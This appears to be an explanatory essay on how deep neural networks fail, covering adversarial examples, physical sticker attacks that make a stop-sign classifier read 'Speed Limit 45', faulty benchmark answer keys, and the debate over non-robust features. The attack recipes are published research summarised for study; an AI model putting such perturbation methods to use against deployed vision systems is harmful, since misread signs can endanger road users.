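# How deep neural networks fail: which common assumptions hold, and what they mean for judging reliability

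## What counts as a malfunction in a deep neural network?

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Developers collect examples with the right answers attached, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs mostly match those answers, so nobody writes the rule that leads from photograph to label. These programs sort holiday pictures, screen medical scans and detect road signs for cars, and all of them get some inputs wrong. To judge how reliable such a program is, we have to decide which outputs count as wrong and make some assumption about how the wrong ones arise.

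### From pixels to test error

A small network that classifies road signs shows how a deep neural network works. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues built it for the experiments in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017). According to lecture slides from the University of Washington, it sorts American signs into 17 classes. Its input is a photograph cropped to the sign and represented as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point. The first layer multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, commonly one that replaces negative sums with zero. The results go into a second layer with its own weights, and so on; "deep" means only that there are many layers. The last layer produces 17 numbers, one for each class. A final step converts them into shares that add up to one,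 and the class with the largest share becomes the label. People often read that share as the network's confidence.

Before training, the network's weights are arbitrary, and so are the labels it gives to photographs. For each training photograph, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's output is from the label a person attached, and calculus shows which way to change each weight to reduce the loss slightly. The training program changes all the weights by a small step in that direction, takes the next photographs, and goes through the whole collection many times. In *Why We Should Take Errors Seriously in the Age of AI*, Campolo contrasts this treatment of error as a quantity to reduce with the work of astronomers and mathematicians from the seventeenth to the nineteenth centuries, who looked for one law that governed all errors of measurement.

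A network with enough weights can lower its loss by fitting accidental features of its training photographs. Developers therefore test the finished network on labelled photographs held out of training, called the test set. The share it gets wrong is the test error. The sign classifier labelled 91% of its test images correctly, so its test error was 9%. This figure is an average over one set of photographs, and it measures disagreement with labels that people supplied.

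### Altered inputs and changed conditions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a paper from 2013, described inputs that an ordinary test set does not contain. A change too small for a person to notice, if someone chose it with care, could alter a network's label more or less at will. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) called the altered inputs adversarial examples. The most familiar one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and a network called GoogLeNet then labelled the picture a gibbon. (A later review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), reprints the picture to illustrate the method.)

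Their recipe turns training around. Training holds the photograph fixed and moves the weights so as to lower the loss. The recipe holds the weights fixed and moves every number in the photograph a little way in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $J$ the loss. The perturbation $\eta$ is the change to add to the photograph, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any single number in the photograph can change. A rule for measuring the size of a perturbation is called a norm, and the norm used here is the largest change to any single number. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an ordinary eight-bit image can record.

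Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a small change can have a large effect because it adds up over many numbers. Suppose the score for a label is a weighted sum of $n$ numbers, with weights of average size $m$. Changing each number by $\epsilon$, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, and $n$ is very large for a photograph. For illustration, with 150,000 numbers and an average weight of 0.01, the panda's $\epsilon$ would raise the score by 10.5 without visibly changing any point in the picture. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) lists several rival explanations. On handwritten digits, a larger $\epsilon$ that still left the digits legible caused a network with a test error of 0.94% to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

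Eykholt and colleagues wanted to produce the same effect as the panda image with a real object, so they computed a set of black and white stickers for a stop sign. A camera in a moving car photographs a sign from changing distances and angles, so their program searched for one pattern that worked across many real and simulated views. It confined the pattern to patches that look like graffiti and penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. With the stickers in place, the classifier labelled the stop sign "Speed Limit 45" in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

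Commercial traffic sign recognition systems are harder to attack than a network that the attackers built themselves and whose weights they can fully access. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested published attacks on commercial systems. Some succeeded every time against certain functions of certain products, but the overall success rate was much lower than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is a common design feature that the paper calls spatial memorization, roughly a memory of signs already detected at a given place.

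Even without an attacker, the inputs a network receives in use can differ from those in training and testing, which is called distribution shift. For example, snow might cover half the sign, or the manufacturer might switch to a different camera. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) cites a network that matched certified ophthalmologists at detecting diabetic eye disease during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the eye photographs because clinic staff had taken them in poor light.

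### From a wrong label to a failure

The danger of a misclassification depends on what people or machines do with the output. Labelling a panda as a gibbon does no harm in a photo album, but mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign at a busy crossing could kill someone, even though it is a smaller confusion. Test error doesn't measure this difference. Two sign classifiers could both reach 91% accuracy, with one mixing up neighbouring speed limits and the other missing stop signs. Freiesleben and Grote accordingly make the amount of variation they tolerate depend on the application, allowing much less in a network that supports clinical decisions than in one that filters mail from fraudulent academic publishers.

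Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, and they use the word "error" differently from machine learning researchers. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. A fault can lie dormant until something activates it, and many errors stay inside the system and never cause a failure.

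The stickers on the stop sign are an external fault. They can cause a wrong label only because the weights already contain an internal fault, a sensitivity to such patterns that stays dormant on ordinary signs. Whether the wrong label counts as a failure or an error depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. It is a failure if the system is the classifier, because the label is the classifier's output. If the system is the whole car, the wrong label is an error in the car's internal state, and a failure follows only if the car drives through the junction. A car that has kept the sign in memory from an earlier frame may still stop, which would fit the results with commercial systems.

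A failure is an output that does not meet the system's requirements for that input. The errors counted in a classifier's test error are failures in this sense if the test labels are correct.

### Can software malfunction at all?

When the classifier labeled the stickered stop sign a speed limit sign, all of its arithmetic was correct, so it is not obvious that anything malfunctioned. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2014) give reasons to think that nothing did.

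On one account, an artefact can go wrong in two ways. It dysfunctions if it does its job less reliably or less well than one can justifiably expect of things of its type, like a starter motor with missing teeth that sometimes fails to start the car. It misfunctions if it does its job but has an avoidable harmful side effect, like a film camera that takes good pictures but overheats. To judge that a particular specimen has either fault, we compare it with normal specimens of the same type. We can't do this with software, because every copy of a program carries the same instructions, so no copy can do worse than the others unless the hardware is to blame. For example, suppose a program should multiply x by y, but the programmer wrote a plus sign by accident. Every copy adds correctly, so on this account the programmer made a mistake but the program does not malfunction.

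The argument seems to fit networks in one respect, since every car in a model range could carry the same weights and give the same photograph the same wrong label. But it also requires a design that somebody got wrong, and it is unclear what that would be in a network. The developers chose a training procedure and a collection of photographs rather than the weights themselves, and both choices may have been sensible. One could define the network's function as whatever its weights compute, but then the network could never fail at its function, and the word "function" would no longer be useful for judging anything.

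de Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can’t Software Malfunction?*, reject the argument even for ordinary software. In their reconstruction it presupposes that engineers have complete control over a machine through the program, and that the program is a self-contained unit. They answer that modern software is too complex for any technique to find every fault in it reliably, and that many people and processes have a part in creating and running it. Performance can therefore get worse with no broken hardware and no design error. In a short summary of the paper de Haas and Houkes add that the questions of what failed, why, and who could have foreseen it generally have no single clear answer. Their objection looks stronger still for networks, since a developer cannot read off from the weights what the label for the next photograph will be.

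Floridi and colleagues allow one loose sense in which software can malfunction. A whole type of software misfunctions by comparison if another type, made for the same job, works without the harmful effect. Their example is a word processor that restarts whenever someone switches to a right-to-left language and indents the text, while a competing product does not. Neural networks can be compared in the same way. When Goodfellow and colleagues included altered digits in the training of a digit classifier, the share of altered digits it got wrong fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its test error on ordinary digits also fell slightly. Most of the weakness was therefore avoidable, as this account requires. The fit is imperfect, since a wrong label is a failure at the network's main job and hardly a side effect. The remaining 17.9% is harder to classify, because at the time Goodfellow and colleagues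 knew of no network that resisted such changes and kept the best accuracy on unaltered inputs.

### Hardware, training and requirement

Fresco and Primiero (2013) argue in *Miscomputation* that malfunction, in the philosophers' sense, is only one of several types of miscomputation. When a network fails, it helps to identify the source of the fault, because faults from different sources need very different remedies.

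Sometimes the hardware miscomputes. A flipped memory cell can change one of the network's weights, causing a device to mislabel a sign that other devices running the same network label correctly. Everybody in this debate would attribute the error to the device, and running the same photograph on another device reveals it.

In other cases, the hardware works but the training went badly. Freiesleben and Grote mention a network for diagnosing pneumonia that owed its good results to confounding details, such as hooks at the edges of the X-ray images. Its arithmetic was correct, but its diagnoses are likely to be wrong in a hospital where the images lack those details. An engineer would say that the weights contain a fault, though nobody can trace it to a line of code.

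Sometimes, too, nobody stated the requirement. The sign classifier has 17 possible labels. Given an eighteenth kind of sign, it will still produce one of the 17, and its developers never specified what it should do instead. Avizienis and colleagues count this as failure too, because a service can fail when the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". Freiesleben and Grote offer a template for the missing requirement, which states what has to stay stable, under which changes, how far those changes may go, and how much deviation is tolerable. For the sign classifier, to use invented numbers, the requirement might be that it still labels a stop sign "stop" with snow on up to a third of the sign, in all but one case in a thousand. Without such a requirement, whether a misread snowy sign counts as a failure depends on what people realise afterwards that they had wanted.

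A classifier that mislabels a stop sign because of stickers falls somewhere between bad training and a missing requirement. No one had specified that it must handle stickers, but real road signs often carry graffiti, and few people would excuse a driver who ignored a stop sign for that reason. Most people would say the requirement was implicit and the wrong label was a failure. That seems right, but it is a judgement about what the system is for, and inspecting the weights could not settle it.

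### What a reliability figure takes for granted

Getting from a test error of 9% to a claim about how the classifier will do on the road takes further assumptions. These are the common ones, in plain words:

- Recorded errors are errors. The count treats the label in the test set as the truth.
- They come from noise, that is, from accidents of the training data or quirks of one network, with no real pattern behind them. (Some could also be artefacts, regular by-products of the processing itself.)
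- They are unlike human errors, so a competent person would neither make them nor see them coming.
- They are rare and scattered, and the inputs close to a failure are mostly safe.
- They are independent, so one failure does not make another more likely. Two networks that each fail on 9 signs in 100 would then fail together on fewer than one in 100.
- Confidence reveals them: when the label is wrong, its share of the output tends to be low.

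## How many recorded errors are errors at all?

A test can record a correct answer as an error if the answer key or the scoring is faulty. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* gives an example from a benchmark, a standard test for comparing systems. In the key, a sum of five dollars was written with a dollar sign, and the scoring program marked the correct answer "5 dollars" wrong. Conversely, if the key is wrong and the network gives the same wrong answer, the program records a success. Researchers have rechecked test items to find out how common both problems are, first with photographs and more recently with programming and mathematics problems.

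### Photographs with doubtful labels

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The largest set holds 50 million drawings, too many to check by hand, so they used a network's predictions to flag labels to which the network gave a much lower probability than to some alternative. They then showed each flagged item to five paid online workers, except in the two largest sets, where they used a random sample of the flagged items. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

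About half of the suspicious labels were wrong, which came to at least 3.3% of all labels on average across the ten sets. The rate was 0.15% for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 10.12% for QuickDraw, a collection of quick sketches. For ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, it was 5.83%, or 2,916 photographs. Most workers agreed on a different label for 1,428 of these photographs, and most saw both the labelled object and the alternative in another 597. The rest showed neither, or the workers could not agree. So about half of the ImageNet labels counted as wrong were plain mistakes, and the others mostly belonged to photographs for which a single label was doubtful.

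Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, started from a network's mistakes instead. They tested a very accurate image classifier on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs for which experts had already listed every label they thought acceptable. The classifier still made 676 apparent mistakes, and a panel of five reviewers examined them all. The title refers to a photograph of an unbaked bagel, for which the accepted label was "dough" and the network answered "bagel". In another photograph, the network labelled a yellow car a taxi, though only the colour suggested it was one. The panel recognised a bridge in the background, worked out the city, looked up its taxis and found that the network was right.

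The panel decided that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%) the network's answer was correct or debatable, or the answer key was wrong. This raised the measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%, cutting the error rate by almost half without any change to the network. The 44% may be somewhat too high, since it includes unclear cases and the reviewers could see the network's answer while they judged it. The panel rated about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understands the classes would find them obviously wrong. In one of these, the network labelled a picture of dough as a jigsaw puzzle.

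### Programming and mathematics problems

Most current benchmarks test large language models, which are deep neural networks that produce text, including computer programs. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. The model writes a change to the code, which counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, in which at least six software engineers examined each of 138 problems. They found that 59.4% had faults in the tests or the description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible to pass, even for someone who could write a correct solution. For example, one set of tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a solution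 that did the same job under another name failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, and problems with unfair tests are bound to be overrepresented among them. The figure amounts to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, since the audit left out the other 362. These problems had also passed an earlier check, in which three experts reviewed every problem before it entered the set.

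OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the full set and calls 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The two estimates are fairly close, given that OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too easy to pass.

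FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a larger share of faulty items. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for todays models* cites an original estimate that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which left 338. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same, according to a company blog post, Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). Few people can check the answers, because a typical problem takes a specialist hours and some take days. This probably explains part of the gap between 7% and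 42%.

### The failures that remain

When models reach about 95% on an old benchmark, developers often assume that the remaining 5% is noise in the answer key and move on to a harder test. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on fifteen benchmarks, most of them simple. They gave the questions to several language models, read every question that at least one model got wrong, corrected wrong answers in the key and removed ambiguous or contradictory questions. One of the removed questions gave the number of cattle stalls as ten at the start and twenty at the end.

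The share of errors caused by the benchmark varied widely. On SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the average number of errors per model fell from 18.8 to 4.3 after the cleaning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 10.1 to 5.2. On the Winograd questions, about what a pronoun refers to, it fell only from 16.6 to 15.0. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so we can infer little about current systems from these counts, but they do show that the developers' assumption was wrong. One model, asked how many buses a school trip needed, correctly divided 4,422 pupils by 6 seats to get 737, then rounded up to 738 with the explanation that one cannot have a fraction of a bus. This real failure would be easy to overlook in a list where half of the entries are faults in the answer key.

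### Successes that are not successes

An audit that starts from the models' recorded mistakes will miss some faulty items. *Jais 3* (2026), which includes an audit of Arabic benchmarks, notes that its method misses defects in items that all the selected models answer "correctly". For example, an item with a wrong answer key goes unexamined if every model gives the answer in the key.

There is some reason to expect such agreement, because if the same people or procedure labelled both the training set and the test set, a network can learn their habitual mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image networks matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and were less accurate on those pictures once the labels were corrected. This did not change the ranking of networks on ImageNet as it stands. But with 6% more wrongly labelled pictures in the test, the small network ResNet-18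 would have scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) found a more extreme case among reward models, which score the answers of other models. One reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, while comparable models agreed with 38%. Land thinks the model had probably been exposed to the test data or tuned too closely to the benchmark.

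Similarly, OpenAI reports that its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model remembered it from the software's release notes. Its code may well have been fine, but we can't infer from the pass whether the model could have solved a problem it had not read about.

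The best model on SWE-bench Pro passed 80.3% of the 731 tasks and failed about 144. If at least 200 tasks were broken, it must have passed at least 56 of the broken ones. Some tasks were broken because their tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. Deleting the broken tasks from the list of failures is therefore not enough to correct the score.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with human judgement in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers of the software projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had already adopted. Even after METR adjusted for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style, which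 I would not call failures of the code, but in others the change did not fix the problem or broke something else.

METR also checked whether the tests had rejected valid changes. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one problem. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% is much higher, partly because OpenAI had selected problems that a model often failed. OpenAI's engineers also judged whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers judged whether it had rejected one. These judgments can differ because a model may write bad code for a problem whose test is unfair.

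### Correcting the error rate

A corrected error rate has to take account of mistakes in both directions. Let $r$ be the recorded error rate, $f$ the share of all items where the network disagreed with the key but gave an acceptable answer, and $h$ the share where it agreed with a wrong key. The true error rate $e$ is then

$$e = r - f + h$$

Suppose a network answers 1,000 items and disagrees with the answer key on 50, for a recorded error rate of 5%. Experts find that 25 of those 50 answers are acceptable. In 10 of the 950 agreements, the key is wrong and the network has made the same mistake. The network has therefore failed on 25 + 10 = 35 items, and its true error rate is 3.5%. Someone who reviewed only the 50 disagreements would report 2.5%. That is slightly closer to the true rate than 5%, but it understates the network's errors, which is worse for a safety claim than overstating them.

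$h$ takes much more work to measure than $f$. A reviewer might read the 50 disagreements in an afternoon, but the 10 hidden failures are scattered among 950 items that look fine. A reviewer who read a random tenth of those items would find one hidden failure on average, and about one time in three would find none.

If nobody has measured $f$ and $h$, we can still say how far off the recorded rate might be. Both quantities come only from items with a faulty key, so together they cannot exceed the share of such items, $k$. It follows that

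$$|e - r| \le k$$

With a recorded error of 5% and a faulty key for 3.5% of items, the true rate could be anything from 1.5% to 8.5%.

The value of $k$ depends on who does the checking. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of a test set that records which of two chatbot answers people preferred. One language model confirmed 191 of 450 suspicious items as wrong. At least two of three models agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. Human checkers also make mistakes. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with an earlier expert revision of the same questions, they found that one of the experts had changed a right answer to a wrong one.

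### Claims of very low failure rates

Wrong labels on 1% of test items hardly matter for a network with an error rate of 20%, but they matter a great deal when the claimed error rate is lower than the share of wrong labels. MNIST has at least 15 wrong labels among its 10,000 test digits. If a network records 5 errors there, a rate of 0.05%, its true error rate could be 0.20%, because it may also have given the wrong answer on 15 digits where the label was wrong too. Two networks that record 5 and 10 errors can't be ranked without looking at the individual digits.

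One way to avoid the problem is to have a program generate the questions together with their answers. Vendrow and colleagues found few or no faults in the logic tests made this way. The method works for counting objects in a list, but not for labeling photographs of real streets, which don't come with guaranteed labels.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a manufacturer claims its sign classifier misreads one sign in 100,000, and that the people who labelled the test photographs got one label in 1,000 wrong. A test on 100,000 photographs would contain about 100 wrong labels and one real failure. Most of the recorded errors would be labelling mistakes, and the manufacturer could show this by checking the hundred or so photographs involved. Checking the other 99,900 would be harder, but the network and the labeller may have misread the same sign in one of them, and a single such case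 would double the failure rate.

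## Do adversarial errors come from noise, from flaws in one network, or from patterns in the data?

Some errors remain however often the labels are rechecked. GoogLeNet labelled an altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon, but the photograph still shows a panda. The source of such an error matters for judging the network's reliability. An error caused by an accident of one training run may disappear when the developers train another network, but if the cause is a pattern in the photographs, every network trained on them may share the error.

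According to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, early work tended to attribute adversarial errors to accidents. If a network has fitted noise in its training photographs, such as a speckle that happened to occur more often in pictures of gibbons, an attacker who finds the speckle can add it to a picture of a panda to get it classified as a gibbon. In Tanay and Griffin's version, the training photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. The boundary between two classes extends beyond that part and can run close alongside it, so a small change can move an image out of that part and into the wrong class. On this view, the remedy is to stop networks from overfitting, and adversarial examples should become less common as training methods improve.

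This explanation does not easily account for transfer, the tendency of an input that fools one network to fool others in the same way. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, measured transfer on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck. The paper used the standard attack, projected gradient descent, which repeats a step like Goodfellow and colleagues' many times while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. The attack made the network it targeted output a chosen wrong class in 99.6% of cases. The same altered images made a newly trained network with different random starting weights output that wrong class in 52.1% of cases.

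Two networks with unrelated quirks would rarely agree like this. These two might have picked up the same chance patterns because they learned from the same photographs, but Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial examples also transferred between networks of different designs trained on separately drawn photographs.

### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer by supposing that different networks learn the same patterns, and that these patterns really do predict the label. To make this precise, take the task of telling dogs ($y = +1$) from cats ($y = -1$). A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1. The feature is useful to degree $\rho$, a positive number, if on average it points towards the right label:

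$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

The average runs over $\mathcal{D}$, the whole distribution that the photographs come from. A speckle that goes with one label only by accident in the training photographs therefore does not qualify. A feature is robustly useful to degree $\gamma$, also positive, if it still points towards the right label after an attacker has done the worst that the rules allow:

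$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\delta \in P}\; f(x+\delta)\, y\Big] \ge \gamma$$

Here $P$ is the set of permitted perturbations $\delta$, such as all those below a certain size, and "min" gives the result under the most harmful of them. A non-robust feature, as the term is used here, passes the first test but fails the second.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ear shape has a usefulness of 0.6 and the permitted perturbations can shift its value by at most 0.1, so it keeps a usefulness of 0.5 under attack. A fine texture might be just as useful, but if the same perturbations can shift its value by 2, its usefulness drops to −1.4 and it points to the wrong animal. Ordinary training doesn't favor ear shape over the texture, because the loss depends only on how well a feature predicts the label.

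*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed that this subtraction is exact when a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values. Goh then looked for useful, non-robust features in photographs of trucks and frogs. None of the basic components of the data was both useful and non-robust, but Goh could build features that were. One method is to combine many faint, fragile patterns into what Goh calls an ensemble. If a hundred uncorrelated patterns each have a usefulness of only 0.05, their sum, rescaled to a variance of 1, has a usefulness of 0.5.

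The other method, which Goh calls containment, mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. The mixture still predicts the label and an attacker can easily reverse it, so it meets the definition of a non-robust feature even though everything useful in it is robust. Goh considers this a flaw in the definition. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous because every dataset contains non-robust features in this sense. The main evidence for non-robust features therefore comes from two experiments.

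### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues first trained a network on CIFAR-10 using standard training. For each training photograph, they then picked a target class and altered the photograph slightly until the network output that class. They limited the Euclidean size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) to 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, would alter each by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very hard to see. They labelled each altered photograph with its target class, so one that clearly shows a deer might be labelled "dog". They then trained a new network from scratch on only these altered photographs and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

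They made two training sets this way. In the random-label set, the target class was chosen at random, so a picture's visible content had almost nothing to do with its label. A new network trained on this set still labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test photographs correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In the shifted-label set, the target was always the next class in the list. Every deer was labelled "dog", for example, so a network that learned from visible shapes would call deer dogs and get nearly everything wrong. The network trained on this set got 43.7% right. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with shifted labels.

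If the perturbations had exploited quirks of the first network, they could not have taught a new network to recognise real dogs. The perturbations towards "dog" must have contained something that real photographs of dogs also contain. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics in the online journal *Distill*, that the result also rules out Goh's mixtures as the explanation. An attack on a mixture would alter only its fragile, useless part. The robust part would still indicate a deer, so the new network would learn to call deer dogs.

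The experiment also tested the explanation that adversarial examples transfer between networks because the networks learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a shifted-label set made with a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this set were also the ones that ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

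### Removing the fragile patterns

The other experiment tries to remove non-robust features from the data. It starts with a network trained adversarially, which means the training program perturbs each photograph in the most harmful way it can find before adjusting the weights. Such a network should rely mostly on robust features, and the numbers in its second-to-last layer represent the features it detects in a photograph.

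For each training photograph, say of a dog, Ilyas and colleagues picked another photograph at random and altered it until it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer as the dog photograph. The altered picture, labelled "dog", contained the dog features that the robust network used. Anything else in it came from an unrelated picture, so it could not help predict the label. They then trained a new network on these robustified pictures without adversarial training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test photographs that each network labelled correctly, first without an attack and then under attack with two different limits on the Euclidean size of the perturbation.

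| Training | No attack | Up to 0.25 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original photographs | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, original photographs | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary training, robustified pictures | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary training, control pictures | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the pictures raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that the weakness depends at least partly on the data, not only on the training method. The changed pictures still gave much less protection than adversarial training, and researchers have since disagreed about the reason.

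### Did the labels give the answer away?

In August 2019, *Distill* published several comments on these experiments. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) asked whether the perturbations were needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 only briefly, reaching 63.1% accuracy on the test photographs, and used it to relabel the 50,000 training photographs. Wallace kept only the 18,768 photographs that it got wrong, unaltered and with the network's wrong labels. A new network trained only on these labelled 49.7% of the test photographs correctly.

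Wallace argues that the wrong labels contain information about the network that produced them, so a second network can partly reconstruct the first. This works even with pictures from an unrelated task. Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothes as digits, then trained a new network on those pictures and labels. The new network classified 91.04% of real digits correctly, although its training data included none.

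Engstrom and colleagues accept the results but think the results support their own view. They argue that the second network must be learning features rather than copying weights, because their experiments also work when the two networks have different designs. For example, a half-trained network might label anything with a green background a frog. A second network trained on its mistakes would learn that green goes with frogs, which is true often enough to help with new photographs. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes. Wallace showed that a network can learn from wrong labels without adversarial perturbations, but what the network learned was useful on new photographs, and noise would not have been.

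Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, raised a more specific doubt, that the perturbations might have included faint traces of ordinary, robust features. Goh built ten provably robust features and trained a simple classifier on the random-label set with these features alone. It labelled 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that matches the figure Ilyas and colleagues give for the nine ImageNet classes. Their figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, so robust features may account for more of the result than Goh's comparison suggests. Goh also calls 23.5% a weak lower bound, because more complex robust features might explain more.

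An example from the reply by Engstrom and colleagues shows how the leak happens. Suppose a robust feature has the value +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is unrelated to the label until the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards whichever label the picture received. This creates a weak but consistent connection that a network can learn. With shifted labels, a dog labelled as a cat starts at −1 and the attack only raises it to −0.9, so the feature still points to the wrong label. Goh's classifier accordingly got only 6.81% right after training on the shifted-label set, which is worse than guessing. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7%, so the shifted-label result is the better evidence.

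### Do the patterns help under other kinds of training?

All these networks learned from labelled pictures. Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a pattern can help with one training task without being informative about the world. For example, if an attacker adds a meaningless mark to the training pictures of one class, a network will learn to use the mark to recognise that class. They suggest that a truly useful feature should help under different kinds of training.

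Li and colleagues therefore added three methods that don't use labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in a diffusion model, it learns to remove noise added to pictures. They trained networks by all four methods on datasets containing only robust or only non-robust features, made with Ilyas and colleagues' procedure. To measure what each network had learned, they trained a simple classifier on its output and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with the original pictures.

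On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 79.1% of the original accuracy under every training method, while non-robust features kept as little as 30.7%. On a set of small ImageNet pictures, non-robust features kept 64.5% under training with labels but only 14.1% in a diffusion model. Similarly, adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

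Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one kind of training. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues, but it doesn't mean the patterns are noise, because a network trained with labels can use them to classify new photographs. Whether such a pattern counts as a "real" feature depends on how we define the word. For a sign classifier trained with labels, the patterns that matter are those that help such networks.

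They also questioned the robustified pictures. Under a stronger set of attacks, which changed each pixel value by up to 4/255, classifiers trained on these pictures had little accuracy, as low as 0.23% for one of the methods that don't use labels. They infer that the data cannot be the only source of the weakness.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples that fool only one network. He trained ten more networks on the same photographs from different random starting weights, then searched for perturbations that make the target network output a chosen wrong class while the other ten still give the right one. This succeeded in 98.6% of cases, almost as often as the standard attack. But only 0.8% of these examples transferred to a newly trained network not used in the search, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

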